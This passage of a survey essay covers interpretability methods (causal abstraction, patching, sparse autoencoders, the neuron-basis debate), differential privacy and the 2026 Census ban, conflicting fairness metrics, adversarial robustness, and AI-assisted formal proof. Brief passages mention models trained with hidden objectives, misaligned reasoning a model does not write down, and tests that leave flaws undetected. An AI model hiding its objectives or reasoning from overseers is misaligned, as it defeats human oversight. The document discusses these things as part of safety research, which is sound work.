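Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a network into another. Some researchers also use the term for ablations, and others for arbitrary changes, so Geiger and colleagues propose treating it as a synonym for an interchange intervention. Causal abstraction adds an algorithm that the network is hypothesized to implement. If patching a neuron changes the output, the researcher learns that the neuron matters, and having written down the algorithm beforehand, can also check whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts.

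Some researchers use patching for mediation analysis, where they have a large advantage over epidemiologists. To split the effect of a training course into direct and indirect parts, an analyst has to make a cross-world assumption about Y(1,M(0)), which nobody can observe. With a network, a researcher can record the relevant neurons' values on one input and insert them into a run on another. The network then outputs the cross-world quantity. Geiger and colleagues point out that nobody can measure and manipulate weather, brains or economies this precisely.

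In an ablation, researchers switch a component off, for example by setting its activation to zero, and see what the network can no longer do. Geiger and colleagues represent this with an algorithm of three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the component is ablated. The algorithm has no variable for the concept the component is supposed to hold, so ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how. In the adding network, zeroing a neuron that holds x + y makes the totals wrong, and so does zeroing one that holds y + z.

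A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features and then reconstructs the activations from it. Developers train it to reconstruct them accurately while keeping most features at zero, in the hope that each remaining feature stands for one concept. In the language of causal abstraction, rewriting activations as features is another change of coordinates, like the step from a and b to S and z. In practice the reconstruction is never perfect, so this change of coordinates loses some information and is only approximate.

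Causal abstraction separates finding a feature from showing that the network uses it. A feature might be active exactly when x + y = 9 and still have no influence on the output. To rule this out, the researcher has to match the feature with a variable in an algorithm, swap its value between inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The same test works for features, rotated directions and single neurons.

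Activation steering fits causal abstraction less well. Researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Adding 5 to the neuron for S raises the total by 5, but so does adding 5 to a neuron for y + z. Steering can also put a network into states that no input would produce. Geiger and colleagues conclude that steering may show how to control a network without showing how the network reasons.

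*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls causal abstraction a useful way to unify the methods that intervene on networks. The unification is partly trivial, since ablation fits the framework only if an on–off switch counts as a variable. It seems most useful for showing how much weaker some tests are than others.

### When the map does the work

Many researchers assume the linear representation hypothesis, under which networks store concepts as directions in the space of activations, as the adding network stores S. Geiger and colleagues left this assumption out of their theory because it might rule out real structure, so they allow any reversible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any such map is allowed, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network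 that solves it, which makes the theory uninformative.

The adding task shows roughly how this is possible. Suppose each of the 1,000 possible inputs puts the network in a different internal state. A sufficiently complicated map can then work like a lookup table that identifies the input from the state, calculates x + y, and labels the state with the result. When the researcher sets S to 9 and keeps z at 3, the map finds a state from which the network outputs 12 and puts the network in it. The score is perfect, but the map has done the addition. Someone could write such a table just as easily for an algorithm that starts with x − y and later adds 2y + z.

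The theorem requires that

1. the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can;
2. different inputs lead to different states in every layer;
3. some state in every layer leads to each possible output;
4. the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps; and
5. the network solves the task.

The second condition excludes a network whose only neurons hold x and y + z. The inputs (4, 5, 7) and (4, 6, 6) put this network in the same state although x + y differs, so no map can recover x + y from that state, and the false hypothesis fails. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the usual design for language models, almost surely meet this condition before training. They argue that it roughly holds in practice too.

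A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. In one task, a small network takes in two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The score for the natural algorithm dropped in the third layer with linear maps, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The apparent evidence about where the network makes its comparisons therefore depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

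For the other task, they used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and later has Kristi give something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned to do this, yet non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, scoring 100% even on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly from the start of training.

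A model that cannot do the task is not running an algorithm that solves it, so these scores must reflect the maps. The experimental results are not quite as general as the theorem, though. One algorithm for the first task, which just copies the first object, scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their maps were too small for it.

### Restricting the map

Researchers can respond by allowing only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the score for linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to count this in favour of linear representations but admit that they cannot formally justify doing so. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. They will also miss anything a network stores non-linearly.

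A second safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the score was low, as it would be for a lookup table with no entries for the new names. Such testing seems to be the most practical reply to the theorem, which guarantees a map for the inputs at hand but does not establish whether anyone can learn it from a sample.

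In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing explanations with explicit alternatives. Their title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard statistics of the time, found brain activity related to social emotions. Méloux and colleagues note that feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly give plausible explanations of random networks. They would treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty. For the Pythia models, an obvious comparison is the same map on a model with random weights. The eight-layer map scores about 100% on both the trained and random models, so its score is no evidence about what the trained model learned.

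Researchers could also penalise complicated maps, but nobody has a principled way to trade simplicity against accuracy. Researchers earlier debated a similar problem with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a concept from a network's activations, and made several proposals without reaching agreement. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case.

This problem resembles identification in causal inference. Just as data on the thousand people in the training example could not rule out the driven enrollees without an assumption, a high swap score cannot rule out the lookup table without one. Interpretability researchers have one advantage, because they can test some of their assumptions on new inputs and random networks whenever they like.

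### Shared benchmarks

The clearest sign of convergence is a shared benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), which has four tasks and five models. In one track, researchers compete to find the components and connections that matter most for a task. In the other, which is based on causal abstraction, they compete to locate a variable of a given algorithm inside a model. The benchmark scores them by intervening on that variable and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

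Distributed alignment search did best in the second track, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons, a disappointing result for a method many researchers had spent years on. The comparison somewhat favors distributed alignment search, because it is trained on examples of the variable it is meant to find and a sparse autoencoder is not. Geiger helped create the winning method, the theory and the benchmark, so the benchmark's existence is weaker evidence of agreement than its use by others.

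A workshop on interpreting language models ran a shared task on the benchmark, with a public leaderboard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods helped in the first track and that non-linear methods brought substantial improvements in the second. After Sutter and colleagues' results, the second finding is hard to interpret, because a higher score could mean that the models store some variables non-linearly or that the flexible maps are doing some of the computation themselves.

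### The argument over neurons

Researchers who agree on a test can still disagree about what to apply it to. Most had given up on testing single neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these concepts.

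In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about as few neurons as autoencoder features are enough to describe a model's computations. Arora and Wu had both worked on the causal abstraction proposal. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) went much further, arguing that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish that idea.

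Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the language model Qwen3-32B, and estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's function broadens during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, so the choice of tools and definitions matters a great deal.

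A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published related results from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its output, this neuron has a single job, even though the inputs that make it fire are unrelated. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

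*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. The evidence for sparsity came from one model. For each token (a word or part of one), Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of the model that were in use, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous critic inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, allowing the same increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Both sides can cite this trend, because larger models use a smaller share of their neurons at a time, but a person trying to follow one prediction has more neurons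 to read.

Another critique, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), notes that interpretability was originally meant to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A small average rise in error does not show that the discarded neurons are unimportant in those situations. Practical tests have given mixed results so far. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but about as good at steering models as trained methods.

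Causal abstraction is neutral in this dispute, because Geiger and colleagues treat the choice of units as a hypothesis to test. But if neurons are good units, researchers can use the network's own coordinates without training a map, which removes the lookup table behind Sutter and colleagues' objection. The existing swap tests are not encouraging, since plain neurons generally did worst in Sutter and colleagues' experiments on the small network and did worse than distributed alignment search on the benchmark. The recent evidence for neurons comes mostly from pruning, descriptions and switching neurons off, so it does not show how well researchers could use neurons to locate the variables of a stated algorithm.

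Some leading groups do not seem to expect a single answer. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will use different tools for different parts of a network. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team has shifted away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into components and explaining how they interact. It now prioritizes describing models at several levels of abstraction and work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down.

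## When a common formalism consolidates a field

Interpretability researchers now share a benchmark but still disagree about which units to test. Three other areas of algorithmic safety research have had more time to settle such questions. Most privacy researchers have adopted a single definition of privacy. Fairness researchers proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness conflict, but they continued to use all of them. Researchers in adversarial robustness, who study inputs altered to fool a classifier, agreed on a test that many of them think measures the wrong threat.

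### Differential privacy

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have taken illegal drugs, and each person gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. This is a form of randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Someone who has taken drugs is three times as likely to say yes as someone who hasn't, so one answer can change the odds that a person has taken drugs by at most a factor of three. An employer who thought there was a 30% chance that an applicant had taken drugs should raise this to 56% after hearing a yes.

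The survey can still measure drug use. If a share p of people have taken drugs, the expected share of yes answers is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, p is about 30%. The margin of error is about twice as wide as it would be with honest answers.

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues turned this idea into a general definition in 2006. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, give the version that is now usual. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record and any set E of possible outputs,

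P(M(x) in E) ≤ e^ε P(M(x′) in E) + δ

Here ε is the privacy loss, and δ allows for small violations. In the survey δ is 0 and e^ε is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The definition doesn't depend on what an attacker already knows, so the bound holds for any attacker. Differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds to what others can learn about them. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can still raise its estimate of a smoker's risk, whether or not that smoker took part.

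Privacy losses add up. If the applicant answers the same question in three surveys, with fresh randomness each time, three yeses are 27 times as likely from a user as from a non-user. The total loss is 3 ln 3 = ln 27, or about 3.3, and the employer's estimate that the applicant is a user rises from 30% to 92%. In general, the total loss is at most the sum of the separate losses, so an organisation can set a budget and stop publishing when the budget runs out. Further calculations on the published results can't increase the loss.

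Older methods lack this property. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a blog post with six co-signers, describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each has one brewery and one bottling company. The law forbids publishing how many people a single firm employs, so the statistical agency publishes only totals for pairs of firms. With invented figures, they might be:

| Pair of firms | Employees |
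|---|---|
| Both firms in North Bend | 25 |
| Both firms in South Bend | 20 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| The publicly owned firms (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 28 |

The last two totals together count North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the South Bend total leaves 32 + 28 − 20 = 40, so North Bend's brewery has 20 employees. The other three firms must then have 5, 12 and 8, so the four totals together determine the size of every firm, although no single total does.

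### The Census Bureau adopts it and loses it

The US Census Bureau first used differential privacy in 2008, for its commuting product OnTheMap. For the main census it still swapped some households' records between areas, and it had to keep the details secret because publishing them would have weakened the protection. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the Bureau decided in 2017 that its older methods would not be enough for 2020. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) later set out the evidence. Researchers had treated the published 2010 tables as a large system of equations and accurately recovered individual records from them. They also compared possible replacements and found that only differential privacy stopped such attacks while leaving the data accurate enough for drawing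 voting districts. Some of the researchers who made the comparison had built the new system, but the attack itself is strong evidence against the old one.

For 2020 the Bureau added random numbers to counts at every level from the nation down to the block, then adjusted the results to be consistent. It measured the privacy loss with a related quantity, ρ, which also adds up across releases. For the redistricting data ρ was 2.63, so the logarithm of the factor by which the data change an attacker's odds averages at most 2.63, which corresponds to a factor of about 14. But if we convert ρ into the usual ε with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, as the Bureau did in public presentations, ε is about 18, and e¹⁸ is about 66 million. Abowd and colleagues warn that a single pair of ε and δ describes the protection very incompletely. The Bureau also published each state's total population exactly and left these totals out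 of the privacy accounting. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study of the effects on redistricting, called the overall guarantees "poorly understood".

People who shared the definition still argued about how large ε should be and what to exempt from differential privacy. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Comment on "NIST SP 800-226"* that differential privacy is widely accepted but that its rapid move into practice exposed many open questions. They were commenting on a draft by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the final version in March 2025 as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines explain how to assess a vendor's claim that its software protects privacy. NIST called the technology relatively mature but said that the lack of standards made it harder to use well.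 The guidelines set no value of ε, and Gary Howarth, a co-author, said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

Fifteen months later the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, banned the method at two of its statistical agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids adding random noise to any statistical product. It orders the agencies to prefer "coarsening", such as rounding or grouping, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, but doesn't affect products already published. The Bureau expects its largest annual survey to comply fully by 2029, and plans to release trial data for the 2030 census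 in mid-2027. BEA says it was "poised" to adopt noise when the order came, and that its new combination of grouping and rounding lets it publish more data than before.

In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a department spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics. She gave no examples when asked. John Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy as its chief scientist, expects most political mapmakers to find coarsened data unusable. Dwork and the co-signers, who include Abowd, attribute the order to political interests. They cite a think tank's complaint that differential privacy makes it impossible to find out whether particular people are citizens.

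The objection about accuracy has some force, whatever the department's motives. A reader of Dwork's post pointed to Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village in New York where the 2020 census reports 17 Native Americans. Nobody outside the Bureau can tell whether these people exist or result from a form filled in wrongly or from the added noise. But the brewery example applies to the replacement too, because combining coarsened figures can still reveal individuals. Coarsening everything enough to prevent this may leave little useful data about small places.

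### Fairness metrics that conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict which defendants will reoffend. Among defendants with no new offence on record after two years, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the label was about equally accurate for both groups, since similar shares of the people who received it went on to reoffend.

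Both claims were broadly correct, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained in 2017 why they can hold together. For one group of people, let

- p be the base rate, the share who will reoffend
- v be the precision, the share of flagged people who will reoffend
- m be the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score does not flag
- f be the false positive rate, the share of everyone else whom it flags.

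As shares of the whole group, correct flags are p(1 − m) and wrong flags are (1 − p)f. Precision is correct flags divided by all flags, so wrong flags must equal correct flags times (1 − v)/v. Therefore

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With a precision of 0.7, a miss rate of 0.3 and 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

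| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Reoffenders missed | 150 | 90 |
| Others flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Others not flagged | 350 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 90/700 = 0.13 |

We could raise the second group's false positive rate to 0.30 by flagging 210 of its 700 non-reoffenders, but only half of the people flagged in that group would reoffend, compared with 70% in the first. We could instead lower the first group's rate to 0.13 and keep its precision, but the score would then miss 70% of that group's reoffenders. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score never wrongly flags anyone.

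Defendants who would not reoffend care about the false positive rate, judges need to know a score's precision, and future victims have reason to care about the miss rate. The theorem proves that nobody can equalise all three in such a case, and people cannot settle which one to give up by proving another theorem. People also dispute the inputs. Courts observe arrests rather than offences, so if the police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high.

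Some institutions have chosen a metric for a particular purpose. Under a 1978 guideline, US agencies treat a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If an employer used the score above and rejected everyone it flagged, 50% of the first group and 70% of the second would pass. The ratio is 0.71, so the procedure would fail, even though the score has equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups. The guideline settles what American employers must check, but a court or a hospital has no reason to adopt the same metric.

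The mathematics did improve the debate by making it clear that ProPublica and Northpointe were asking for different things. Until then, each could suspect the other of a mistake. Their disagreement resembled that of De Lara's two analysts of the hiring process, who differed about what to hold fixed.

### Robustness within a norm bound

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier give the wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. To study this mathematically, researchers needed to define a slight change. The most common choice was to limit how much any single pixel value may change. A classifier f is robust at an image x, within radius r, if

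f(x + d) = f(x) for every change d whose largest entry is at most r in size.

The largest entry of d is one of several norms, which are measures of the size of a list of numbers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this entry is usually limited to 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white.

A simple linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Each picture in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and classifies the picture by whether the sum is positive. An attacker who knows the signs can shift every number by 0.031 in the harmful direction and move the sum by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.95. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the shifts would cancel and the sum would typically move by less than 0.02.

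The norm bound made claims about defences easy to refute. If a team said that its defence worked at 8/255, anyone could disprove this by finding a change within that limit that fooled it. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, and got round six of them completely and a seventh partly. Many of the defences had only made successful changes harder for the usual attacks to find. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, later tested every entry with the same set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best-known defence from 2017 classified about 44% of pictures correctly under these attacks, and the best entry of 2024 about 74%.

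In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues questioned the point of this progress. They found hardly any realistic situations in which an attacker would be limited to tiny changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it or try a different one. The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes sideways by one pixel can turn some pixels from black to white, which far exceeds the limit, but the picture looks the same.

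Robustness under one norm doesn't guarantee robustness under another. One common norm measures the largest change to any pixel value, with a limit such as 0.031. Another measures the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, usually with a limit of 0.5. Changing one pixel value by 0.5 stays within the distance limit but breaks the single-value limit. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.031 stays within the single-value limit but gives a distance of 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.7. These norms suit attacks on language models even less well, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while two requests for the same dangerous instructions can have no words in common.

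Gilmer and colleagues saw some value in the research. Small changes are among those a real attacker could make, so a classifier that fails on them is not secure. But success on the benchmark is little evidence that a classifier can withstand the other changes. Researchers still had a reason to work on the narrow problem, because they could measure their progress on it.

### Five candidate conditions

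These histories and those of the causal formalisms suggest five conditions that might help a formalism consolidate a field, meaning that most researchers state their results in it and build on one another's work.

| | Differential privacy | Fairness metrics | Norm-bounded robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed target | Mostly | No | Only as a stand-in for real attacks |
| Guarantees that combine | Yes | No | Not across norms |
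| Cheaper or better than rivals | Better under attack, but it costs accuracy | Cheap to calculate | Easier to test than realistic threats |
| Shared external test | Reconstruction attacks | Shared data, but no agreed score | Public attacks and a leaderboard |
| Institutions that require it | The Census Bureau, until 2026 | Some, for hiring | None of note |

An agreed target seems to matter most. Of the three areas, only fairness lacks an agreed target, and it is also the only one without a dominant formalism. But people can agree on a target for convenience, as robustness researchers did when they consolidated around 8/255 even though they mostly did not believe that attackers were limited to it. Agreement on the target is not enough, since economists and computer scientists both want average causal effects and still use different notations. A shared formalism may also produce the agreement,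 because researchers who have adopted a definition of privacy may come to mean that definition when they use the word.

People have a reason to share a formalism when its guarantees combine. If two agencies publish statistics about the same people with privacy losses of 1 and 0.5, the total loss is at most 1.5. If the second agency withholds some figures instead, nobody can calculate a total. Fairness metrics do not combine like this, because two tests can each have equal selection rates across groups but unequal rates when used together. Suppose an employer requires applicants to pass two tests, and half of each group passes each test. In one group the same people pass both, so 50% get through. In the other, passing one test is unrelated to passing the other, so 25% get through. Methods can still spread without guarantees that combine, as target trial emulation and direct preference optimization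 did.

A formalism spreads more easily if it needs fewer resources or gives better results, as direct preference optimization did. Differential privacy is a partial counterexample, because the Census Bureau had to build a new system and accept less accurate small counts in return for stronger privacy protection. Fairness metrics are a clearer counterexample, because anybody can calculate all of them in seconds, yet none has displaced the others. Identity preference optimization needs no more resources than direct preference optimization and corrects a known fault in it, but hasn't replaced it.

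An external test lets outsiders show that someone is wrong, as the attacks on the nine defences and on the 2010 census's record swapping did. But economists built their canon of research designs mostly without such a test, since they could seldom compare a result with an experiment. Researchers can also share data without sharing a test. Many fairness researchers have used the COMPAS data, but each can report success on a different metric.

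Institutions can adopt a method quickly and can also drop it, as the Commerce Department did with differential privacy in June 2026. They seem to have less influence over which formalism researchers prefer. Differential privacy was already the standard definition among computer scientists who study privacy when the Census Bureau chose it for the 2020 census. The Commerce Department's order still lets outside researchers who use the Bureau's data protect their own results with it. The four-fifths rule has been in force since 1978 but has not become the general definition of fairness.

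No condition on the list is therefore both necessary and sufficient. The evidence is also thin because it comes only from famous formalisms. Some forgotten ones may have met several of the conditions, and nobody has counted them.

### One formalism or several

The case for a common formalism is clearest when results have to be added together, as privacy losses do. A common language, or at least a reliable translation, also makes errors easier to find. In the dispute over M-bias, for example, both sides could check the same calculation, and nobody could defend the claim that adjusting for the collider was harmless.

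A common formalism can also lead a whole field to overlook the same problems. Robustness researchers spent years on small changes to pixels partly because those were the changes their definition covered. If fairness researchers had defined fairness as equal precision across groups from the start, they might have taken much longer to notice that false positive rates differed between groups.

Reis and La Cava (2025) make a related argument about AI alignment in *Towards Integrated Alignment*. They divide the field into behavioural approaches, which look at a model's inputs and outputs, and representational approaches, which look at its internal workings, and say that the two communities communicate little. They call for "strategic diversity", which means checking a model for misalignment with different methods from those used to align it. They illustrate the risk of using the same method for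 both with a cleaner who turns on the ceiling light, sweeps up the insects still in view, and leaves. A health inspector who uses the same light will find the room clean, although the rest of the insects are under the sofa.

Suppose a model has 100 flaws, a behavioural test finds 90 of them, and the developers train those away. The same test then finds none of the remaining ten, so the model appears perfect. A test of the model's internals that also finds 90% of flaws would find nine of the ten if its misses are unrelated to those of the first test, but none if it misses the same flaws. Diversity also has a drawback, as Reis and La Cava acknowledge. If each of two tests wrongly flags 5% of sound models, using both can wrongly flag nearly 10%.

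As evidence, they cite an experiment in which four teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. One successful team both inspected the model's internal features and attacked its behaviour, but one team's success doesn't show that combining the methods was necessary. Their comparisons with immune systems and computer security explain why diverse defences can help, but don't measure how independent the available tests of AI models are.

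Reis and La Cava also want a more unified field, with shared terminology, conferences and databases of known failures. A unified field can still pursue diverse strategies, because one formalism can describe many methods. Differential privacy covers hundreds of algorithms, and causal abstraction can express both patching and ablation. Using two formalisms does not guarantee independent checks. An analyst who assumes ignorability in potential outcomes and another who draws a graph that implies it will both be wrong if driven people are more likely to enrol.

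Reis and La Cava's argument supports having several methods but gives little guidance on how many formalisms to have. The best argument for keeping several formalisms is that nobody yet knows which alignment target is right, as Jha and colleagues' three ideals of alignment illustrate. While people disagree about the target, choosing one formalism would probably settle the question by accident, in favour of whatever is easy to express in that formalism. Once they agree, keeping several becomes a greater disadvantage, especially if they need to combine their guarantees. Reis and La Cava doubt that everyone will accept a single terminology and suggest tutorials that translate between subfields. These take much less work than a merger, and people can abandon them if they don't help.

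### Cheap formal proof

Until recently, reliable translations between formalisms required people with the time and skill to prove them. AI systems have made proving them much easier. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the project found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

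Faulty proofs have sometimes been an obstacle. Specialists accepted Galles and Pearl's equivalence argument for over a decade, though a proof checker would have rejected it at once. In privacy research, Min Lyu, Dong Su and Ninghui Li showed in 2017 that several published versions of a standard technique for answering many queries did not protect privacy as claimed. Machine-checked proofs for each algorithm and the code that runs it would remove this kind of error, and they may soon be easy enough to produce routinely.

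Better or more carefully checked proofs would not have removed most of the obstacles in these histories. The fairness conflict can be proved in three lines of algebra, but checking that proof would not settle which error rate a court should equalise. A better proof about M-structures would not have helped Rubin and Pearl decide whether seat-belt use belonged in one. Proving that a classifier resists every change of up to 8/255 would not stop an attacker from knocking over the stop sign. The Commerce Department banned differential privacy for reasons other than doubt about its theorems.

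Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification were also unusually well suited to the method, because mathematicians had agreed for decades on what the statements meant. Someone who wants to translate assistance games into a theory of embedded agents must first decide what counts as the same agent in both, and a proof checker will accept a useless definition as readily as a good one. Researchers can now try many definitions and quickly find out what follows from each, which should help. But easier proof could also encourage fragmentation, since a small group can now develop its own formalism in depth without persuading anyone else to work on it. Large shared libraries of checked mathematics counteract this, because reusing an existing definition is easier than writing a new one and proving everything again.

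The next few years should show how much the effort of proving theorems was holding alignment back. If it was the main obstacle, theorems that translate between the field's formalisms should soon become common. If they remain rare, or if researchers prove many that hardly anyone uses, the difficulty was probably in agreeing on what to prove.
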